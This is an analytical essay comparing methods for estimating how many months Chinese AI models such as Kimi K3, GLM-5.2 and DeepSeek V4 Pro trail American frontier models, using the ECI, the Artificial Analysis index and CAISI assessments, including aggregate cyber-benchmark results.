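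Interpolation takes account of how close the scores are, but it assumes that American capability rose steadily from one release to the next. Developers finish models some time before they release them. Citing Anthropic's system card, scaling01 reports that employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and puts its ECI at about 161. If that was the version it later announced, Anthropic had a model well above Kimi K3's level nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. Counting from internal use would lengthen the lag, but nobody outside the companies knows those dates for most models, American or Chinese.

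**Trend lines.** scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's records and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. If the American line is at A(t) on a given day, the Chinese line is at C(t), and the American line rises by b points a month, the lag is

lag = (A(t) − C(t)) / b.

For Kimi K3's release this gave 6.08 months, longer than anything in the bracket. The method treats both countries alike and doesn't jump whenever someone releases a model. It also shows whether the lag is growing, which happens when the Chinese line rises more slowly than the American one. scaling01's line for Moonshot rises 13.8 points a year and the one for OpenAI rises 14.3, so Moonshot's lag behind OpenAI would grow by about 0.4 months a year.

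A weakness of fitting a line is that one new model barely moves it, even when the change is real. If Kimi K3 had been a leap beyond earlier Chinese models, a line through all of them would have hidden most of it, and scaling01 concedes that this could put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage. Kimi K3 doesn't seem to have been a leap on this index, though. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line.

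The "American trend line" row in the table is based on when Epoch AI's fitted line for American models reached Kimi K3's actual score. This smooths out the timing of American releases but leaves the Chinese model's score unadjusted.

The quickest method is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains per year. On 1 September the best American model, Claude Fable 5, was 5.15 points above Kimi K3. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so this gap equals 4.4 months.

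Dividing the difference in scores by the monthly rate of progress gives 4.4 months on both 16 July and 1 September, because neither country set a record between those dates. But the time since an American model passed Kimi K3's level grew by a month and a half. The division treats the latest American record as if it had been set on the day of the estimate, which is reasonable just after an American release but gets steadily less accurate until the next one. Comparing the Chinese score with the trend line's value on the day of the estimate avoids this problem and gives 6.7 months for 1 September.

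### When the frontier changes speed

Division also assumes that a point always takes the same time to gain. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the index doesn't ensure that the two take equally long. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to early 2026 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024.

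Suppose the frontier has been rising by 6 points a year and then speeds up to 14, its rates before and after reasoning models arrived. Four months after the change, a Chinese model is 8 points behind. The frontier gained 4.7 of those points in the last four months. The other 3.3 took 6.7 months at the old rate, so the true lag is 10.7 months. Dividing 8 by the new rate gives 6.9 months, and dividing by the old one gives 16. The correct divisor is the frontier's average rate since it was at the Chinese model's level, but calculating that average requires already knowing the lag.

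If American progress has sped up, a single straight trend line fitted to the American record scores falls below the newest ones. The line reaches recent scores later than the models did, which makes the Chinese lag look too short. Fitting a line to the Chinese scores in the same way partly cancels this error, provided progress in both countries sped up at about the same time.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 16.7 points above Kimi K3's September score. At 14 points a year, that gap converts to a lag of 14 months, but the American frontier had passed Kimi K3's level only eight months before. The conversion gave too long a lag because the frontier had moved faster than 14 points a year. Epoch AI changed its fitting method between the two scores, so the 16.7 is inexact, but a small shift in the scale can't account for a six-month discrepancy.

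The averages quoted earlier for open-weight models in 2026 show the same pattern. At 14 points a year, their 8-point gap would be 6.9 months, but Epoch AI gives the average lag as four months. Either the frontier was moving much faster than its long-run trend over the relevant period, or the matching rule was more generous than the one for China. Faster frontier growth can't fully explain the shorter lag in the early part of the year, when the record score rose at close to its usual pace.

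### The newest lag the scores allow

In its latest full set of ECI scores, from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 157.3, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max with 156.4, DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro with 155.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 152.0. By the rule as written, China was 5.9 months behind on that date. Counting from the nearest American record below Kimi K3's score instead gives 6.8 months.

The 5.9-month lag also depends on a small difference in scores. With the one-point allowance, Kimi K3 counts as equal to any model scoring up to 158.33, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55. If GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 0.22 points lower, or Kimi K3 0.22 points higher, the lag would have been counted from GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and would have been 4.3 months.

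Leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions has the same effect. The standard GPT-5.4 scored 156.5, two points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the first American model to score higher than Kimi K3 becomes the standard GPT-5.5, also released on 23 April. Excluding the Pro versions may make sense if the question is what ordinary users can get, but not if it is what American companies can build.

The two ends of Kimi K3's 90% interval, 154.7 and 159.7, give the same two lags. At 159.7, the lag is 4.3 months. At 154.7, Qwen 3.8 Max becomes the best Chinese model and the lag stays at 5.9 months. The American scores are also uncertain, so the true range is somewhat wider. Four to seven months is about as precise an estimate as these data allow.

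Chinese companies have since released stronger models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. On a different index, it scored above Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). None of these three models is in the September scores. If no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3, the lag would have reached nine months by 5 December, so nine months is an upper limit.

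By the September scores, an ECI from about 157.6 to 160.7 would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind on the day it was announced, because its lag would be counted from GPT-5.5 Pro. With an ECI from 160.7 to 161.5, the lag would be counted from Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and would be 4.5 months. For a shorter lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to match Claude Fable 5 to within a point, and the lag would then depend on the date of the next American record, in the autumn.

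## Lags read from the Artificial Analysis index

Kimi K3.1 Pro is missing from Epoch AI's September scores, but it had a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index the day Moonshot announced it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages several benchmarks into one score from 0 to 100. scaling01 used this index for the shorter of the two lags given for Kimi K3 at the start, 1.2 to 1.6 months. Chinese models' lag behind American ones is usually shorter on this index than on the ECI, in one case by about six months.

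### What goes into the index

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, contains nine tests. The methodology page of Artificial Analysis gives their weights:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office tasks from long business projects | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across apps such as Gmail and Salesforce | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
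| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a project to accept | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks done by typing commands | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks, done the same way | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making answers up | 15% | Yes |
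| HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions from many fields | 10% | No |

The index is the weighted average of the scores:

index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉),

where each s is the model's score on one test, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Ten more percentage points on FrontierCode raise a model's index by 1.5, and ten more on GDP.pdf raise it by 0.5. The private tests, whose questions or answers developers can't see, carry 60% of the weight.

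Artificial Analysis wrote two of the index's nine tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, and took the others from outside sources such as the software companies Zapier and Cognition. It runs all nine itself, giving every model the same instructions. Epoch AI, by contrast, takes most of the ECI's results from developers and other people's leaderboards.

The way a test is scored can change its influence on the index, even if its official weight stays the same. AA-Briefcase gives each model a chess-style rating, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1,000. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points to its index at the test's 15% weight. Dividing by 3,000 instead would make differences between models on this test count for a third less, without changing the official weight.

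Language models do much of the grading. AA-Briefcase uses six judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses panels to reduce each judge's bias towards models from its own family. The tests are mainly in English. The American judges and the English tests could each slightly lower Chinese models' scores.

### Weights chosen by hand

Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results and adjusts its index accordingly. Artificial Analysis instead sets its weights in advance, so a percentage point on a given test counts the same however hard it was to gain.

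The invented models P and Q from earlier are eight ECI points apart. A simple average of their scores on the easy, hard and far-too-hard tests is 43.4 for P and 56.9 for Q, a gap of 13.5 points. Replacing the far-too-hard test with a second easy one raises P's average to 76.2 and Q's to 89.5, though neither model has improved. If the second easy test replaces the hard one instead, the gap shrinks to 1.1 points. A fitted index should keep the models about eight points apart in all three cases.

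However, Q is ahead of P in all of these averages. If a single ability explained every score, any sensible average would rank the models in the same order, apart from noise, and matching a Chinese model to its nearest American neighbours would give the same lag on every index. When this method gives very different lags on two indices, the models must have different strengths, or some of the scores must be inaccurate.

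### Nine versions in a year

Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of the index in 2026, counting small revisions, and seven of them date from August or later. It replaces tests as the best models approach full marks. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, while the frontier moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The blogger estimates that one version change moved published scores by about 30% on average, and by up to 50% for the most affected model.

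Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. In April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2.6 shared the open-weight lead with 54 points, six behind GPT-5.5. In June, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, and GLM-5.2 took the open-weight lead with 51. Comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that open models had got worse.

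Each new version of the index also requires new results for old models. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of models with their index scores. On 2 November, six days after version 5 came out, only 15 of the 87 models he could match to an Artificial Analysis page had a total score on that version. An analyst who wants to know when the American frontier first reached a given score has to wait for the missing results or use an outdated version.

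Version 5 changed the picture of Kimi K3.1 Pro within days. On 23 October it had 55 points on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That was 11 more than Kimi K3, as Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, reported. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it the first time an open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5:

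| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old version of the index and 11 behind on the new one. On the old version it had also passed Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, so its lag on 23 October was probably less than 52 days. On the new version it trailed GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis had tested by 3 September, so its lag was at least 50 days.

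Almost all of the new 12-point gap to Claude Opus 5.5 comes from four tests that Artificial Analysis added or replaced in version 5. Multiplying each difference in scores by the test's weight gives its contribution:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 points or more |
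| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These add up to at least 11 points. The other five tests carry half the weight and together contribute about one point. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on one of those five, Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

### The published lags

Raschka's December estimate avoids the version problem by using the Progress Index, a separate scale that Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5 to track models over time. Raschka compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, or about six months. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

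Raschka counts a model from when its weights become public. By that rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the remaining 29 of the 93 days passed afterwards. Customers could already use it through Moonshot's service on 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported the 93 days as the time Moonshot took to reach the American level, which makes Moonshot look slower than it was.

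On the same scale, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from 2024, was only 71 days behind.

Yaroslav Bulatov (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied nearly the same matching rule to version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 scored higher than every earlier one. The widest lag was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. The narrowest was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2, the best open model when Bulatov collected the data on 17 June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

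Using one version of the index for every model keeps the scale constant, but today's tests are far too hard for the models of 2023. Those models all score near the bottom, and yaroslavvb warns that their order there is noisy. Solar Mini, a small model, scored above Llama 2 70B and other clearly stronger models, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand. The early part of yaroslavvb's chart is therefore the least reliable, though the gap has narrowed too much since DeepSeek V3 for the change to be only noise. Instead of using one version throughout, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the history into eras and looks at the benchmarks that mattered in each.

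Dborin (2026), in the half-jokingly titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through open models' shrinking lag on the index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, then repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open model's lag was 93 days.

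The average of 18 lags, each measured on a single test, can be longer than the lag measured on an index that averages tests, because no closed model is best at everything. An open model has to match whichever closed model is best on each single test, but on the index it only has to match one closed model's overall score.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

In July, scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag on the Intelligence Index and on the ECI with the same methods. The model and the day were the same too, so only the index differed:

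| | Intelligence Index (version 4.1) | ECI (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American model below | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February |
| Nearest American model above | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March |
| Lag from these neighbours | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag from trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Future of the trend lines | They cross in late 2027 | They don't cross |

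The choice of index adds more than three months to the estimated lag by either method, and it also affects whether China appears to be catching up at all. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, gave a judgement in between, that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

The ECI column uses a provisional score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's September score of 157.3 still places the model between the same two OpenAI models, so the lag estimate remains 4.4 to 5.3 months.

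Kimi K3 isn't a freak case. The author applied the rule that yaroslavvb uses, the first model to score at least as high, to Epoch AI's September scores for American record-setters:

| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | about 8.5 months (GPT-5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | about 7 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |
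| Kimi K3 | 1.2 months (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

Even if DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI score were at the top of its 90% interval, its lag would be about five months, more than twice its lag on the Intelligence Index.

The two indices agree closely about most models, but even a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. Before any ECI results for Kimi K3 existed, scaling01 fitted a formula for converting one index's score into the other's. It predicted an ECI of 158.3 for Kimi K3, with an 80% range of 154.5 to 162.0. The provisional score was 155.5, which is inside that range. (The September score is closer to the prediction, but it comes from a refit that raised the top American models by about as much.) A miss of 2.8 points is small for such a formula, but at 14 points a year it equals 2.4 months of American progress.

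A high correlation between two indices therefore doesn't show that they would give similar lags. Zhu (2026) found something similar in *The Price of Intelligence*, which measures how fast AI prices fall for a given level of quality. Removing the benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the models' ranking (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift for an estimate of 0.73.

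### Why the answers differ

**The bounded scale.** scaling01 points out that the Intelligence Index can't go above 100, so progress may look slower near the top, where the American models are. Correcting for this reduced the average error of the formula for converting between the indices by 37%. But the bound can't explain the difference in lags between neighbouring models, because stretching the top of the scale still leaves Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Only the trend-line estimate could change, and scaling01 had already fitted a curve that flattens towards 0 and 100 for that estimate. scaling01 also stretched the scale to check whether the fast progress of Moonshot and Z.ai was an artefact of the bound, and their peak rates remained higher than those of the American companies.

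datamager's work offers a better test, since it changes the method and keeps the tests. datamager took Artificial Analysis' results and merged them with item response theory, on a scale with no maximum and no hand-chosen weights. Kimi K3 scored 1,846 and the best American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1,900. datamager puts the frontier's speed at 302 to 519 points a year, so the 54 points equal 1.2 to 2.1 months. Dividing points by speed is a rough method, but the result is close to scaling01's lag from the original index and nowhere near the ECI's. So neither the ceiling nor the hand-set weights seem to matter much here. That leaves the tests themselves.

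Agent tasks and short coding tasks made up 58% of version 4.1, and scaling01 thinks this skews the index. Dborin's finding that the coding lag had almost disappeared fits that explanation. Mathematics probably matters as much. Artificial Analysis dropped its competition mathematics test in January, whereas about a third of the results behind Kimi K3's preliminary ECI were in mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Part of the disagreement between the index and the preliminary ECI therefore comes from the ECI's greater emphasis on mathematics.

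But the share of coding and agent work doesn't explain why the gap widened in October. By the author's count, the weight of such tests rose from 50% in version 4.3 to 60% in version 5, yet the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The kind of coding tested seems to matter more. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the work has to pass automatic tests. But it scores at most 28% on FrontierCode, where the work also has to be good enough for a project's maintainer to accept, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 46%.

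**Training towards visible tests.** Developers can see which public tests are in a popular index and prepare their models for them. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests to 40% in version 4.2, introduced in September, and said this was to make gaming harder. Version 5 raised the weight to 60%. *How far behind are open models?* put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which is some evidence that they depend more on public tests.

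Kimi K3.1 Pro's results only partly fit the idea that Moonshot trained mainly for public tests. Its two widest gaps are on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public and together account for almost 7 of the 12 points. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers may have had little reason to prepare for it. The gap on HLE-Diamond is harder to explain. That test is a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a public test that was already in the index, so training for public tests should have helped Moonshot do well on it.

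Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode over the next few releases could provide more evidence. If Chinese models catch up quickly on the public test but stay behind on the private one, targeted training becomes a much better explanation. For now, the evidence for the mix of abilities is stronger.

### What the index is good for

scaling01, who prefers the ECI, still thinks that the Intelligence Index ranks models well and that its rankings match users' experience. scaling01's objection is to the word "intelligence", and "everyday usefulness" would be a fairer description. Most of the work that people pay AI models for looks more like AA-Briefcase or Terminal-Bench than like FrontierMath. On that kind of work, Kimi K3 offered in mid-July roughly what the best American models had offered five to seven weeks earlier. An investor worried about cheap competition for OpenAI and Anthropic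 probably cares more about this lag than about the one on the ECI.

Artificial Analysis also scores new models quickly. Kimi K3 had an index score within a day of its announcement, when scaling01 could only estimate its ECI. Artificial Analysis runs the full set of tests on each model, so a score doesn't depend on which results outsiders happened to publish.

A model's index score can vary widely with its effort setting, even when all models are tested under the same rules. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on version 5 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lag read from the index is based on models' most expensive settings, so a business that uses cheaper ones may see a different gap.

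## The US government's estimate

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own test results from the same spring implied a gap of about two months. Most of the difference comes from three tests.

### From task difficulty to odds

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it fits individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks. Each model i has a capability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model solves the task is

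p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))).

The ECI gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, while CAISI uses the same slope for all tasks. CAISI says it chose the single-slope version because it is simple and predicts results well.

CAISI reports capability in points, scaled so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. If two models are d points apart, the stronger one's odds on any task are higher by a factor of

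10^(d/400).

This is the formula for chess-style ratings again. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about 14 times as high. What that does to the chance of success depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
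| 90% | 99% |

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus 40, and the factor is between 11 and 18.

CAISI's fit gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Without these weights, CAISI's 489-task version of SWE-bench Verified would count about sixteen times as heavily as its 30-task OTIS-AIME mathematics set. The May fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

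CAISI then plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models. It gives the lag both as the usual distance between the two countries' frontiers and as a match with a particular older model. In May, both came to about eight months, and the matching model was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

### Three tests carry most of the gap

CAISI published scores on nine of the benchmarks for the newest models:

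| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 39 points |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 points |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 points |
| Sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 points |
| Sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 points |
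| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 points |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 points |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | none |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 points |
| | **CAISI score** | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 460 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, called "capture the flag" challenges. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning.

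These three tests account for most of the gap between the two models in a simple average. Averaging scores within each domain and then across the five domains gives GPT-5.5 83% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 63%. Of the 20-point difference, CTF-Archive-Diamond accounts for 7.8 points, ARC-AGI-2 for 6.6 and PortBench for 3.4. The other six tests together account for about two points.

Mathematics contributes only 0.4 of a point, although it has a fifth of the weight. The problems come from high-school competitions, and all three models get more than 90% of them right. Tests like these bring models' scores closer together in a simple average, but they have little influence on the strong models' positions in CAISI's fit or Epoch AI's.

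None of the three tests shows a difference in odds close to a factor of 14. On ARC-AGI-2, going from 46% to 79% multiplies the odds by only 4.4. This is consistent with the formula, because the factor of 14 applies to single tasks and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 90% chance of solving each task in half of a test and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half. It will score 50%. GPT-5.5 will solve 99% of the first half and 61% of the second, for a total of 80%. The odds calculated from these totals differ by a factor of only four.

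The SWE-bench Verified results, where the odds differ by a factor of 1.5, are harder to reconcile with a single capability score. Either DeepSeek V4 Pro is better at fixing bugs than its overall score implies, or many of the tasks it fails are ones that hardly any model can solve.

### Two months or eight

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's technical report makes V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The report doesn't include CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench or the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used.

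Without those three tests, CAISI's own table leads to almost the same conclusion as DeepSeek's. On the other six, averaged by domain, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 84.1% and Opus 4.6 scores 84.7%. DeepSeek's model is ahead on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience. The two sides disagree about which tests should count, but they needn't disagree about the model's score on any of them.

CAISI illustrates the contrast with two charts side by side, one of the tests that DeepSeek reported and one of tests from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind. The second chart leaves out the tests on which the model kept up, so it exaggerates the contrast. The eight-month figure doesn't have this problem, since CAISI calculated it from the whole suite, which it had committed to beforehand.

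Independent measurements support both DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate. Companies choose which tests they publish, but Artificial Analysis runs its own, and Yaroslav Bulatov's matching rule gave 2.2 months for the same model on its index. On Epoch AI's index, the same rule gave about 8.5 months and matched the model to GPT-5, as CAISI did.

The match with GPT-5 is also an average over quite different abilities. In December 2025, CAISI published a table of GPT-5's scores that has four tests in common with the May table:

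| Test | GPT-5 (December table) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May table) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is ahead of GPT-5 on all four tests. CAISI may have changed its setup between the two evaluations, which could account for some of the difference, especially on SWE-bench Verified. Still, if the two models are equal overall, GPT-5 must have scored higher on other tests. The estimate of an eight-month lag is a poor description of DeepSeek V4 Pro's mathematical ability.

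Statistical error matters less than the choice of tests. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the American frontier gained roughly 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or a little over 30 a month. The 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek V4 Pro's score therefore equals a bit less than a month of progress. That margin accounts for chance variation on the tasks in the suite, but not for the possibility that the suite was badly chosen.

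CAISI's estimate of eight months is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in Epoch AI's September scores, at 151.0 to 149.2. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April, and its lag that day was five months. Treating CAISI's eight months as China's lag in May may therefore overstate it by about three months, at least on the ECI.

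### GLM-5.2 in July

Two months later, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Counting from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro set its record on the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 6.1 months behind when it was released on 16 June and 6.9 months behind when CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July.

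In cyber, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026, so the lag is about four months. UK AISI found the same on its narrower cyber tasks.

It is tempting to see the drop from eight months to six as two months of catching up. The detailed scores, with two newer American models for comparison, give reasons for caution:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
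|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | not available | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% | 87.1% | 89.6% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
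| SMT 2025 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

The two Chinese models score within about two points of each other on every test outside cyber, yet CAISI matched one with an American model from August 2025 and the other with one from December. GLM-5.2's better cyber results probably explain part of this difference. Uneven American progress may also contribute. On the ECI, the highest American score barely rose between August and November 2025. If the same was true on CAISI's scale, a small gain in points would have moved a Chinese model past several months of American releases.

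The July fit also used a different set of tests, with 15 benchmarks in four domains. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, which removed the abstract reasoning domain, and added ExploitBench to the cyber domain. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. If the four remaining domains still counted equally, each one's share rose from 20% to 25%. These changes could have moved the estimate in either direction, because the lag depends on how GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models did on the tests that were added or removed.

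CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 is again close to the ECI's lag of about seven months and well above the 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. The developer, Z.ai, again gave the most generous account, placing GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding when Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60% in the May table.

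### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's later assessments of Chinese models concentrate on cyber capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. It doesn't give a lag in months. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, a bigger difference than its stated error of 0.9 would suggest.) Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

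The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Of the attack's 32 steps, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

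These results suggest that the lag in mid-July was roughly three to five and a half months. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched with a model from February. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April and scored 40.7% in the July report. An American model therefore probably passed Kimi K3's level between February and late April. This estimate is tentative because Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, which also makes its confidence interval wider than the other models'.

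CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They compare the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier.

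The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, soon cited both findings as reasons to stop assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cyber. The conclusion is fair, but it wasn't new by November. CAISI's July assessment had already implied a cyber lag of four months, shorter than the five months that the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests.

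### How far to trust it

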